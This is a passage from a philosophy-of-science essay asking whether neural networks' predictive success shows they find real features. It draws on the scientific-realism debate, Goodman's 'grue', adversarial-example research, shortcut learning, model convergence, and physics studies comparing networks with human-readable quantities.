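Chang (2003) disagrees, arguing in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about the fluid were central to the theory's successes. The historian William Whewell likewise wrote in the nineteenth century that Laplace's hypothesis depended entirely on heat being a material substance. Finn's account suggests that Laplace needed his theory of caloric in 1816 but no longer needed it by 1823. In 1816 he used it to get from the measurements to the number 1.5, so the fluid did contribute to that result, although the result was right partly by luck.

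Hindsight is a more general worry. The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) thinks that realists' replies to the argument from abandoned theories win only Pyrrhic victories. He later objected that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it succeed, so the two are bound to match. Psillos answers that scientists often identified the parts responsible for a theory's success at the time. In 1783, for example, Laplace and Antoine Lavoisier pointed out that measurements of specific heat didn't depend on what heat was. Einstein similarly insisted on recovering Newton's law as a special case because it already explained 531 arcseconds per century of the drift in Mercury's orbit, leaving 43 for his own theory to explain.

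Laudan had anticipated the reply that a theory's success supports only some of its parts. He thought it conceded too much, because realists who don't specify which parts are supported no longer have a reason to believe the theory's deepest claims. Psillos answers by specifying the parts, which requires a theory whose parts someone can list.

### A network with no list of parts

A critic can delete the sentence "heat is a fluid" from Laplace's argument and check whether the conclusion still follows. The same check can't be run on a neural network, because it contains no sentences and, as Boge points out, researchers do not use its individual weights to represent anything about the system they are studying.

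Researchers can still test what information a network needs. Boge describes a study in which physicists trained a network on simulated particle collisions to detect a hypothetical particle. They then adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer stood out. In one version of the simulation, the network could then only guess. In another, its performance fell to guessing only when they also removed a second variable, related to the angles at which particles flew apart. The physicists thus learned, without interpreting the network's weights, that its success depended on information about those quantities.

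This is probably the closest anyone can come to applying the realist reply to a network, but it works best for variables people already know. The hospital could adjust its data so that immune cell count, tumour size and every known mutation no longer predicted survival. If the network still predicted well, it would have to be using something else. The test would not show whether that was an unknown feature of tumours or the delay before someone froze the samples.

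Psillos's second condition raises another problem. Breiman's 32 networks reached about the same error in different ways, so another network could have replaced any one of them without loss. A realist who applied the condition strictly would believe only in what all 32 shared. The realist also can't use the defence against the charge of hindsight, because nobody who trains a network can say in advance, as Laplace could, which of its assumptions are speculative.

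A category that a network outputs is easier to test in this way than the features inside the network. The hospital could train a new network on patients from other hospitals and check whether it grouped the D tumours together again. If it did, the category would have survived a change of model, much as Balmer's formula did when physicists gave up Bohr's orbits. Biologists would then have more reason to believe in D, but not in any particular feature that either network used to find it.

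## Whether prediction can tell real features from artefacts

Groups D and E both predict survival, but E may only be the samples that were frozen late. Finding group D again with a second network would support it, though a second network might also find group E again. Biologists therefore need some way to tell a feature of tumours from a product of how people collected or processed the data. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows why a good fit to past cases isn't enough to make this distinction.

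### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman's definition calls a thing grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2040, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has therefore been grue as well. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules disagree about every emerald first examined after that date. A held-out test could not tell the two rules apart, because its emeralds were also examined before 2040.

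Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if people can rightly extend it from past cases to new ones. The obvious complaint that the definition of "grue" mentions a date applies equally to "green" for someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2040, otherwise green). This person would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, otherwise bleen". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts Goodman's conclusion that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying and reasoning, which may be a historical accident.

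W. V. Quine argued that our sense of similarity deserves some trust because it evolved: green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. However, he expected sciences to stop relying on this "muddy old notion of kind or similarity" as they matured, until all that mattered was which predicates appeared in the most successful theories. Buckner points out that Quine's argument doesn't rule out projectible predicates that seem unnatural to people.

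Our ancestors didn't have to sort measurements of gene activity to survive, so evolution did little to prepare pathologists to classify tumours, and the fact that D looks unnatural is only weak evidence against it. But Quine's reassurance doesn't extend to the network either, because training selected its categories for success on samples from one hospital, not over millions of years in changing conditions.

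### Pictures with the wrong labels

Image networks gave researchers a reason to take non-human categories seriously. An *adversarial example* is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network classifies it differently. One network labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such mistakes come from patterns that carry real information about what a picture shows, rather than from random quirks of the training data, as many researchers had assumed.

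Their definitions treat a feature f as anything that assigns a number to a picture x. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is *useful* if, on average, its number points towards the correct label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robust* if this remains true after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

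A *non-robust* feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and makes no distinction between the two kinds.

To test whether non-robust features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat". They altered the picture very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". The resulting collection looked to a person like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right labels. In one version they chose the new class at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat".

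| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The collection labelled by the fixed rule provides the stronger evidence, because everything in it that looks like a dog is labelled "cat". A network that had learned only visible features from it would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations.

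However, the ordinary test pictures came from the same source as the originals. The experiment therefore showed that the invisible features carry information about these photographs, but it did not show whether that information comes from the animals or from how people took, selected and stored the pictures.

### What later work made of the invisible features

Later researchers have mostly accepted the result but disagreed about what it means. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), for instance, proposes that many of the features are small but highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

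Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful in general. They built sets of pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels; in one, the network learned to restore pictures covered in random noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each network had learned. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, ordinary training on non-robust features kept about 65% of the accuracy that the original pictures gave, but training by restoration kept only 14%. For robust features the figures were 88% and 86%.

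Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. That may go too far, because a pattern could help to tell cats from dogs and still be of no use in restoring a damaged picture. But if other ways of learning from the same pictures make so little use of the pattern, there is less reason to think it is a discovery about cats.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with wrong labels and again got networks that could classify ordinary pictures. However, they found that only some adversarial examples use features of the data. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. If an altered picture also changed the copies' answers, the alteration had probably used a feature of the data. If it fooled only the original network, it had exploited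 a blind spot in that network, which they call an "adversarial bug". The effect of these bugs was easy to undo. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures designed to fool only one network, that network returned to the correct label for 86% of them, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network's features overlap, so a small change aimed at one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in ordinary networks as in networks trained to resist attack. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. In artificial tasks, the share of attacks that also worked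 on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements became more alike.

This weakens one of the arguments for invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that an alteration which fools one network often fools another because both use the same feature of the pictures. The networks might instead share a weakness that is only a by-product of superposition, the way they compress information. Superposition can't easily explain the whole result, though, because a new network would not learn to recognise ordinary cats from such a weakness.

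The two accounts may also be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained a tiny network on 100 artificial features, 70 of which were non-robust. When trained to resist attack, the network dropped exactly those 70 and had less superposition as a result. But Elimadi had made the 70 features thirty times weaker than the rest, and the features of large networks may not divide so neatly into robust and non-robust.

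### Between signal and noise

A pattern that predicts well in new cases isn't random noise, but Buckner argues that it could still be an artefact rather than a real feature. For example, the coloured discs of a lens flare in a photograph are a good guide to where the light was and how bright it was. But the discs weren't in the scene, and a different lens would have produced different ones.

Signal processing provides a more exact example. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. A signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0 and stays there for a while is approximately

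(4/π) × (sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …)

With ten terms, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 at x = 0.157, shortly after the jump, before settling near 1. With a hundred terms, it still reaches about 1.18, but at x = 0.016. Adding more terms moves this "Gibbs overshoot" closer to the jump without making it much lower. The overshoot is an excellent guide to where the signal jumps, but using it to estimate the signal's height gives a value about 18% too high.

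People can't identify artefacts just by asking whether a pattern makes sense to them, because a pattern can be real even if people can't perceive it. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

Buckner also thinks that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on people's purposes. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, and an engineer might use the overshoot to find jumps. Purposes do determine whether a pattern is a nuisance, but not where it came from, and a biologist who asks whether E is a type of tumour is asking about E's origin.

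### A scanner mark

A network can score well by using a *shortcut*, a feature that carries no information about the disease itself. Suppose a hospital trains a network on scans of 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people. One scanner, which staff use mostly for the sickest patients, leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. The mark appears on 950 scans of ill people and 50 scans of healthy people. A network that answers "ill" whenever the mark is present, and "healthy" otherwise, classifies 950 scans in each group correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. It would also get about 95% right in a held-out test on another 200 ill and 200 healthy people from the same hospital.

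In general, if the mark appears on a share a of the ill and a share b of the healthy, and the groups are equally large, the network's accuracy is

½ (a + 1 − b)

At a second hospital where marks appear at random, a equals b, so the accuracy is 50% no matter how common the marks are. At a hospital that mostly used the marking scanner for healthy people, the accuracy could be as low as 5%.

Training can also favour the shortcut over a genuine sign of disease. Suppose that 85% of ill people and 15% of healthy people have a shadow on the lung, and that within each group the shadow is no more common on marked scans than on unmarked ones. If a scan has the mark but no shadow, the chance that the person is ill is

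0.95 × 0.15 / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 77%

If it has a shadow but no mark, the chance is 23%. The most accurate yes-or-no rule at this hospital therefore follows the mark and ignores the shadow. On the held-out test, that rule would be 95% accurate, and a network that used only the shadow would be 85% accurate. At the second hospital, the network would still be 85% accurate, but the rule's accuracy would fall to 50%.

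The mark and the shadow are like "grue" and "green", with a change of hospital in place of a change of date. A test at the second hospital would expose the mark as an artefact, but only because marks are random there. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact, since a genuine shadow might be rarer at a hospital that sees patients earlier in the illness.

The mark even meets a well-known standard for a real pattern, though the pattern is in the hospital's records and not in the disease. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) adopts Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, and predictions clearly better than chance. Listing 2,000 diagnoses takes 2,000 bits, one per person. Someone who has the scans could instead state the rule about marks and record the exceptions in roughly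 570 bits.

Freeborn also holds that a model understands its subject only if stable principles connect the two. The mark fails this condition because its connection with illness lasts only as long as staff keep their habits.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Boge uses the term *functional concept proxy* for something inside a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks, but not in every task where the concept would. For example, in a picture-generating network, researchers found units that matched the concept "tree". Switching off more of these units made the network produce fewer trees. Other units in such networks produced greyish-violet smudges that nobody would regard as part of a bedroom. Boge takes the smudges as a sign that the networks have learned correlations between pixels and lack the web of meanings that a human concept has.

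A proxy can succeed for bad reasons. Boge discusses this as the "Clever Hans Problem", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. One network played a computer pinball game better than people do. It moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over the switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges.

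Boge calls the opposite case the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network succeeds by using features that hold across large and varied datasets, but nobody has a concept for those features. Scientists then have the predictions without understanding why they succeed, and can't build a theory on them. The hospital's group E could be a Clever Hans case and group D an Actually Smart Hans case, yet both pass the held-out test.

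Boge doubts that adversarial examples show that machines have alien concepts. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive who had put on a little make-up, we would not credit the officer with an alien concept of the fugitive. But a feature that is easy to disturb can still be informative. Holding a match to a thermometer distorts its reading, but the thermometer still measures the temperature of the room when left alone.

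### Tracing a pattern to its source

Photographers aren't fooled by lens flares because they know what causes them. Buckner wants researchers to understand networks' artefacts in a similar way, by classifying them and finding which design choices cause each type. Researchers have already done this for some artefacts. Early picture-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their images. Researchers traced these to the size of the steps in which the networks built up an image, and found a way to reduce them.

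Finding a source of error can be strong evidence that a feature is an artefact. If the hospital's log showed that almost every E sample had been left for two hours before freezing, biologists would have good reason to suspect E. They couldn't be certain, because the emergency patients whose samples were delayed might also have had a distinct type of tumour.

Failing to find a source is much weaker evidence that a feature is real, because nobody has a complete list of possible sources. A catalogue of the artefacts that networks produce would not include the scanner mark, which was in the images before anyone trained a network on them. The hospital would also need to investigate its equipment and routines.

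### Agreement between different methods

Sociologists often can't check a survey against a known right answer, so they ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it keeps coming up. Buckner recommends this approach, called *triangulation*, for networks too. But agreement is useful only if the methods would not all make the same mistake. Researchers who don't know which design choices produce which artefacts won't know what to vary.

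The most obvious reason two networks would make the same mistake is that they were trained on the same data. Suppose a network finds a group of tumours that biologists think is equally likely to be real or an artefact of one hospital's records. If another network trained on the same records would find the group 90% of the time in either case, finding it again leaves the odds even. A network trained at a hospital with different routines would also find a real group 90% of the time, but might find the artefact only 10% of the time. If that network finds the group, the chance that it is real rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

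Agreement between networks trained on the same data can rule out a quirk of a single network, as the four extra copies did in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, but it can't rule out a scanner mark.

### Whether scientific models converge

Some researchers see growing agreement between independently built models as a sign that the models are getting closer to reality. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some represent a molecule as a string of letters and others as atoms in three-dimensional space. The study gave different models the same structures and checked whether structures that were close together in one model's internal space were also close together in another's.

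Even models with very different inputs agreed to some extent. Among the models that predict the energy of materials, those with smaller errors resembled the best model more closely. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

Their other findings suggest that shared data explain part of the agreement. For familiar kinds of material, models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design but different training data. For large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the materials models performed badly, yet by measures of overall similarity they agreed even more than on familiar materials, because they had all lost much the same information. Conversely, the model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well without resembling the other good models. It did worse than one of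 them, however, on a more varied set of molecules.

Another reason to be cautious about convergence between the models of materials is that they learned mainly from energies calculated using density functional theory, an approximate method for working out how electrons behave. If the approximation has systematic errors, better models may converge on those errors too.

The measures of similarity can also mislead. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common scores rise as networks get larger, even when the networks are unrelated. For one type of score, the score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of units in a layer and n is the number of test items. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there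 are more layers.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which items they paired and counting only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. For networks trained on pictures and text, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that studies of models of atoms have conflicting results, and calls for a similar check on the trend that Edamadaka and colleagues found.

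Networks can be similar before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights resembled one another more than trained ones did, so part of the similarity comes from their shared design. Shared inputs can also make models similar. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) compares two models of atoms. The models have very different designs, but both receive each atom's atomic number, so the comparison includes controls for agreement that only reflects the periodic table.

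The evidence so far supports some convergence between models, especially in which things they place close together, but it is only weak evidence that they have found the same real features. Two models could also organise molecules in broadly similar ways but differ in a particular category, so overall similarity is little evidence that any one category is real.

### Changing the feature

Buckner also proposes changing a feature to see what else changes. While living in Germany, he had migraine auras, jagged shapes that spread across the field of vision, only when he cycled through one forest where sunlight flickered between the trees. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but a drug that prevented the aura would not have changed the forest.

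For this test, researchers have to change the feature itself rather than the model or its input. If they added the scanner mark to a healthy person's image, the network would classify the person as ill, but the person would still be healthy.

The hospital could test group E by cutting each new sample in two, freezing one half at once and the other half two hours later. If the network put the late halves into E whichever tumour they came from, E would be an artefact. To test D, biologists could grow tumour cells in the laboratory and alter the genes whose activity leads the network to assign a tumour to D. If the altered cells then spread faster or resisted treatment, D would be much harder to dismiss. They could do this before anyone had translated D, as long as they knew which genes to alter.

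Buckner applies the same idea to proteins. Networks may predict how proteins fold by using complex "interaction fingerprints" spread across the whole molecule. If chemists could use these fingerprints to produce the folds they wanted, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprints are not mere artefacts.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The spots in measles are a real feature of the illness, but making them fade does not cure it. Similarly, D might be real but only an effect of whatever kills the patients. In some sciences, intervention isn't possible, since astronomers, for example, can't alter a galaxy. Buckner accepts that causal control may be too strict a requirement, and that some sciences may have to settle for a pattern that holds up in many different situations.

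These experiments still test predictions, such as whether the late halves will go into E. But unlike a held-out test, they create conditions in which a real feature and an artefact should give different results. Usually somebody has to suspect a particular artefact first, but randomising can reduce that need. If the hospital decided at random who handled each sample, which freezer it went into and how long it waited, none of these could be linked to how ill the patient was, except by chance. If a group still predicted survival, there would have to be another explanation. But randomising can't remove differences between the patients themselves, such as how sick people lie in a scanner.

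## How much of what networks find can be put in human terms

An experiment could show that group D is a real feature of tumours even if biologists still couldn't describe it. Only experiments can show how often networks find things that people can't describe. Physicists have some of the best evidence, because they can simulate data from laws they already know and check whether a network recovers the quantities in those laws. Their results are also relevant to Schwartz's claim that a network always does better than the readable quantities physicists extract from it.

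### A pendulum in three numbers

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, described a network called SciNet. One part, the encoder, reduces a set of observations to a few latent variables. Another part, the decoder, has to answer a question using only those variables. In one test, the observations were 50 positions of a simulated pendulum whose swing gradually died down, and the question was where it would be at some other time. Its acceleration a followed the equation

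a = −κx − bv

where x is the position, v is the velocity, κ (the spring constant) sets how strongly the pendulum is pulled back, and b (the damping constant) sets how quickly the motion dies away.

The researchers gave SciNet three latent variables and trained it on 95,000 examples, without specifying that two constants were enough. After training, one variable tracked the spring constant, another tracked the damping constant, and the third was unused.

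The match was easy to find because the researchers had chosen both constants themselves and could check whether each latent variable followed κ or b. Someone with no theory of pendulums would have had two numbers that predicted the motion and no idea what to compare them with. The training also favoured this result because it encouraged the latent variables to vary independently of one another, as κ and b did in the simulated data. Iten and colleagues say that the textbook quantities emerged under this assumption of independence, and that more complex systems may lead to entirely new variables that are hard to interpret.

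In another test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and had to predict them for the following weeks. Its latent variables were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, as in Copernicus's system. But the researchers had simulated circular orbits and allowed each latent variable to change only by a fixed amount per week. The angles seen from the Sun meet this restriction because they change at a constant rate, about 6.9° a week for the Earth and 3.7° for Mars, while the angles seen from the Earth do not. The sum of the two Sun-centred angles also meets it, growing by 10.6° a week, so the network could store mixtures of them. An astronomer who knew about Copernicus could easily separate these mixtures into the two angles.

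Researchers can learn how many variables a system needs without a hypothesis about what they are. Physicists describe the state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, with two numbers, and that of a pair of qubits with six. SciNet's errors fell sharply when it had two latent variables for one qubit and six for a pair. Iten and colleagues also proved that fewer variables can't be enough if the answers depend smoothly on them. Without that condition, a single number could encode several, for example by alternating the digits of two numbers in one long decimal.

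### Counting variables from video

SciNet received measurements that people had already chosen, such as positions and angles. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from video, with 49,152 numbers per frame. They trained a network to predict the next frames, then estimated how many independent variables its internal states contained.

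The estimate relies on how the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours found. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by four, and in four dimensions by sixteen. The researchers measured this growth among the network's internal states, then trained a second network to compress those states into the estimated number of variables.

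The researchers tested the method on a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another. Physicists describe it with four variables, the angle and rotation speed of each arm. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the university's account of the work, the program estimated that it needed 4.7. The program was also tested on systems for which the right number is unknown, and it returned 8 variables for an "air dancer" (the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealerships), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for flames in a fireplace.

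Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, so 4.7 became 4, because positions and velocities come in pairs. The method required no knowledge of pendulums, but this step used some general physics.

The four variables were harder to interpret. Two loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The team tried to match the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but nothing fitted well. Columbia Engineering reports that Chen was confident the variables were valid because they predicted well, although the team did not yet understand the program's "mathematical language".

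Another of the team's experiments suggests a simpler explanation for this than an untranslatable remainder. They trained a small network to calculate familiar quantities from all four variables. It recovered the angles of the arms with errors of about 10°, and the speeds of rotation with errors of about 90 and 130 degrees per second. These errors are large, but much smaller than those obtained using the same number of variables from a standard statistical method. The four variables therefore contained much of the familiar information, but they did not match the familiar quantities one to one.

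Suppose a program described a pendulum by u = angle + speed and w = angle − speed, in suitable units. Neither u nor w would match anything in a textbook, but half their sum is the angle and half their difference is the speed. A network can mix quantities in far more complicated ways without losing any information. The Columbia team's program found the same number of variables after every restart, but a different set. A variable that changes with every restart is a poor candidate for a new physical concept, even if the whole set describes the pendulum well.

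Later work made the variables look more familiar. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) required the variables to change smoothly, and obtained more orderly paths for the double pendulum. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports variables that change continuously, as angles and speeds do, whereas the earlier method's variables jumped during a video. For a single pendulum, one of the new variables rose as the angle fell. At least part of the strangeness of the original variables therefore came from the training method.

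The same paper casts doubt on the earlier counts. In its tests, the Columbia method gave 3.5 variables for the double pendulum, which has four, and 4.5 for an elastic pendulum, which has six. The paper's own method gave 4.0 and 6.0. Rounding to an even number would have corrected the Columbia method's first estimate but not its second, so the figures for the lava lamp and the flames are uncertain too.

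### What a network adds to physicists' own quantities

In particle physics, researchers can compare a network with quantities that experts have refined for decades. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, used simulated collisions, some of which produced hypothetical new Higgs bosons. These particles decay before they reach the detector, so physicists have to infer them from what they leave behind. The most useful quantity is the invariant mass. For two decay products with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, it is given by

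m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

in units where the speed of light is 1. If the two products came from one particle, m is that particle's mass. Two that fly apart in opposite directions with 500 units of energy each, and equal and opposite momenta, must have come from a particle of mass 1,000.

The researchers trained networks on 21 raw measurements, on seven masses that physicists had calculated from them, or on both. They compared a deep network, which had several hidden layers, with a shallow one, which had only one. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

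| Network | Raw measurements | Physicists' quantities | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The shallow network needed the physicists' seven masses, but the deep one hardly benefited from them, which suggests that it had already extracted most of the information they contain from the raw measurements. The deep network also did much better on the raw measurements than on the masses alone, so it had found useful information that the masses leave out. In a search with 100 new particles among about 1,000 other events, using the raw measurements instead of the masses would raise the strength of the evidence from 3.6 to 4.9 standard deviations, close to the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery.

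The gap was much smaller in a second task, which involved particles predicted by the theory of supersymmetry. The best deep network scored 0.876 using raw measurements and 0.869 using the physicists' quantities. How much a network finds beyond the known quantities depends on the problem.

In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt treat the Higgs result as a sign that networks can acquire physical concepts nobody taught them. The scores alone don't establish this, because the network may have reached the same decisions without calculating the masses. The scores also don't show that the extra information is beyond human understanding, since the comparison included only seven readable quantities.

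### Removing what is already known

*What is the Machine Learning?* (Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, 2017) is the study Boge describes, in which a network could no longer detect a hypothetical particle once its mass did not stand out. The particle decays into an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, and the network had to distinguish these pairs from ordinary ones. To remove the information in the invariant mass, the researchers weighted each event in inverse proportion to how common its mass was, a procedure they called "data planing". If 2,000 events had one mass and 100 had another, each of the 100 would count twenty times as much. After weighting, every mass was equally common, both among the pairs from the new particle and among the ordinary pairs.

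A deep network scored 0.989 on the original data, and a new one trained on the weighted data scored 0.494. In a second version, the particle also affected the directions in which the electron and positron tended to fly. After the researchers removed a measure of that difference as well, the score was still 0.532. They could not say how much of the small remainder was physics and how much came from sorting the masses into bins.

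In the first version, the test showed that the network had no untranslated information left, but the researchers had designed the particle so that mass was the only difference, so they knew what to remove. Boge and de Regt point out that weighting the data changed the other quantities so little that someone without the concept of invariant mass might not have noticed what was missing.

Planing leaves more information for a network to use when the data are more complicated. Many collisions produce jets, narrow sprays of particles that usually start from a quark or gluon but can also come from a heavier particle. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) describes a network trained to classify jets after the researchers had planed away the jets' mass. On unaltered data it still scored 0.778, about 11% below a network trained normally. This shows only that the network could use information other than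 mass. Physicists have many other quantities for describing jets, and these may cover what it used.

### Searching for the missing quantity

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, used a network to find a readable quantity that physicists had overlooked. The task was to distinguish jets that come from W bosons, heavy particles that often decay into two quarks, from jets that start with a single quark or gluon. A network given images of the jets had an AUC of 0.9531. A smaller network that combined six standard quantities reached 0.9504, a small gap but larger than the statistical uncertainty.

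To find out what the six quantities lacked, the researchers took pairs consisting of one W jet and one ordinary jet. A classifier orders such a pair by giving one jet a higher score than the other. They collected the pairs that the two classifiers ordered differently, and searched 7,545 candidate quantities for the one that most often agreed with the image network on those pairs. The candidates all came from a family called energy flow polynomials, which combine the particles' shares of the jet's momentum with the angles between them. The winner was

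Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

where z_a is the share of momentum in cell a of the image, θ_ab is the angle between cells a and b, and the sum runs over every choice of four cells. Squaring the shares gives more weight to the most energetic particles. The sum is zero unless the jet has at least three separate directions, so it measures how far a jet departs from the two-pronged shape expected of a W boson.

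Adding this quantity to the other six raised the score to 0.9528, matching the image network's within the uncertainty. Physicists could say what the quantity measured, but had not used it for this purpose before. On this task, finding the right readable quantity eliminated the network's advantage, contrary to Schwartz's "always".

However, the seven quantities did not reproduce what the image network was doing. The two classifiers ordered about 3% of pairs differently, almost exactly as many as before the researchers added the seventh quantity. Counting the particles in a jet, a quite different idea, closed nearly as much of the gap, with a score of 0.9525. So Faucett and colleagues had found a readable classifier that performed equally well, but not necessarily a translation of anything inside the network. Some of the disagreement may be unimportant, because two copies of the same network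 trained from different starting weights would probably disagree about some pairs too.

The network was still useful as a guide for choosing polynomials. Starting from the jet's mass and momentum, the researchers needed seven polynomials to match the network. When they instead chose polynomials by how well they corrected mistakes, the score never rose above 0.951, because the search wasted effort on pairs that even a perfect classifier would get wrong.

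The result is easier to read when it uses fewer quantities. A network given the mass, the momentum and 486 polynomials scored 0.9535, slightly more than the image network. A physicist could explain any one of these 488 quantities, but the whole collection barely counts as a translation into human terms.

### The gap in newer classifiers

Schwartz's own example was the top quark, which usually decays into a W boson and another quark and so tends to produce a jet with three prongs. *Jet Classification Using High-Level Features from Anatomy of Top Jets* (2023) reports that a classifier built from physicists' quantities performed comparably to the Particle Transformer, one of the best networks for classifying jets, with results within two to three standard deviations. The comparison concentrated on features large enough for the coarser part of the detector to pick up. *Retrieval of Boost Invariant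 Symbolic Observables via Feature Importance* (2023) reports that 10 readable quantities did about as well on top quarks as the full set of 62 they were drawn from. That result doesn't show how far the 62 fall short of the best network.

Readable quantities do not always allow a classifier to match a network's accuracy. *Top-philic Machine Learning* (2024), a review, describes a jet classification task in which standard quantities gave an accuracy of 86.9% and a transformer gave 91.3%. Adding 31 additional readable quantities brought a classifier within 2% of the transformer.

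*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) examines the inside of a small Particle Transformer trained to recognise top quarks. The network had 16 "attention heads", components that determine how much influence particles have on one another in the calculation. Six of them recovered 97.3% of the full network's AUC, but guessing would recover about half, and about one in 25 random choices of six heads did as well. The network's internal states were more closely related to quantities that describe two-pronged jets than to the three-pronged ones that physicists regard as the proper target. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the network had learned to identify the W boson inside the top quark's jet. If so, physicists can describe this part of its method in ordinary terms.

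Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) made the most careful attempt to measure the part of a network's findings that known quantities don't capture, in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (QCD is the theory of quarks and gluons). Their network sorts jets into ten types, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The network was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best classifier they could build from 108 known quantities.

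The gap of 14.6 percentage points supports Schwartz's premise that the machine keeps an advantage, but Neeraj and Sarkar treat it as an upper estimate because the classifier built on known quantities was still improving as they gave it more data. They also found, unexpectedly, that the network could identify types of particles, such as muons, without labels, because the simulation had recorded each particle's energy using its exact mass. When they set all the masses to zero, accuracy fell by 10.6 points. This drop can't simply be subtracted from the gap, because the network had never seen such data in training. But it suggests that part of the network's advantage came from mass, a familiar property that the simulation had left in the data.

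They also tried to remove the known quantities from inside the network by altering its summary of each jet so that no linear formula could recover any of the 108 quantities. Accuracy fell to 41.3%, compared with 69.9% when they removed the same amount of random information. The network therefore depended heavily on quantities physicists already measure. The 41.3% is again an upper limit on its accuracy without them, because nonlinear traces of them may have survived.

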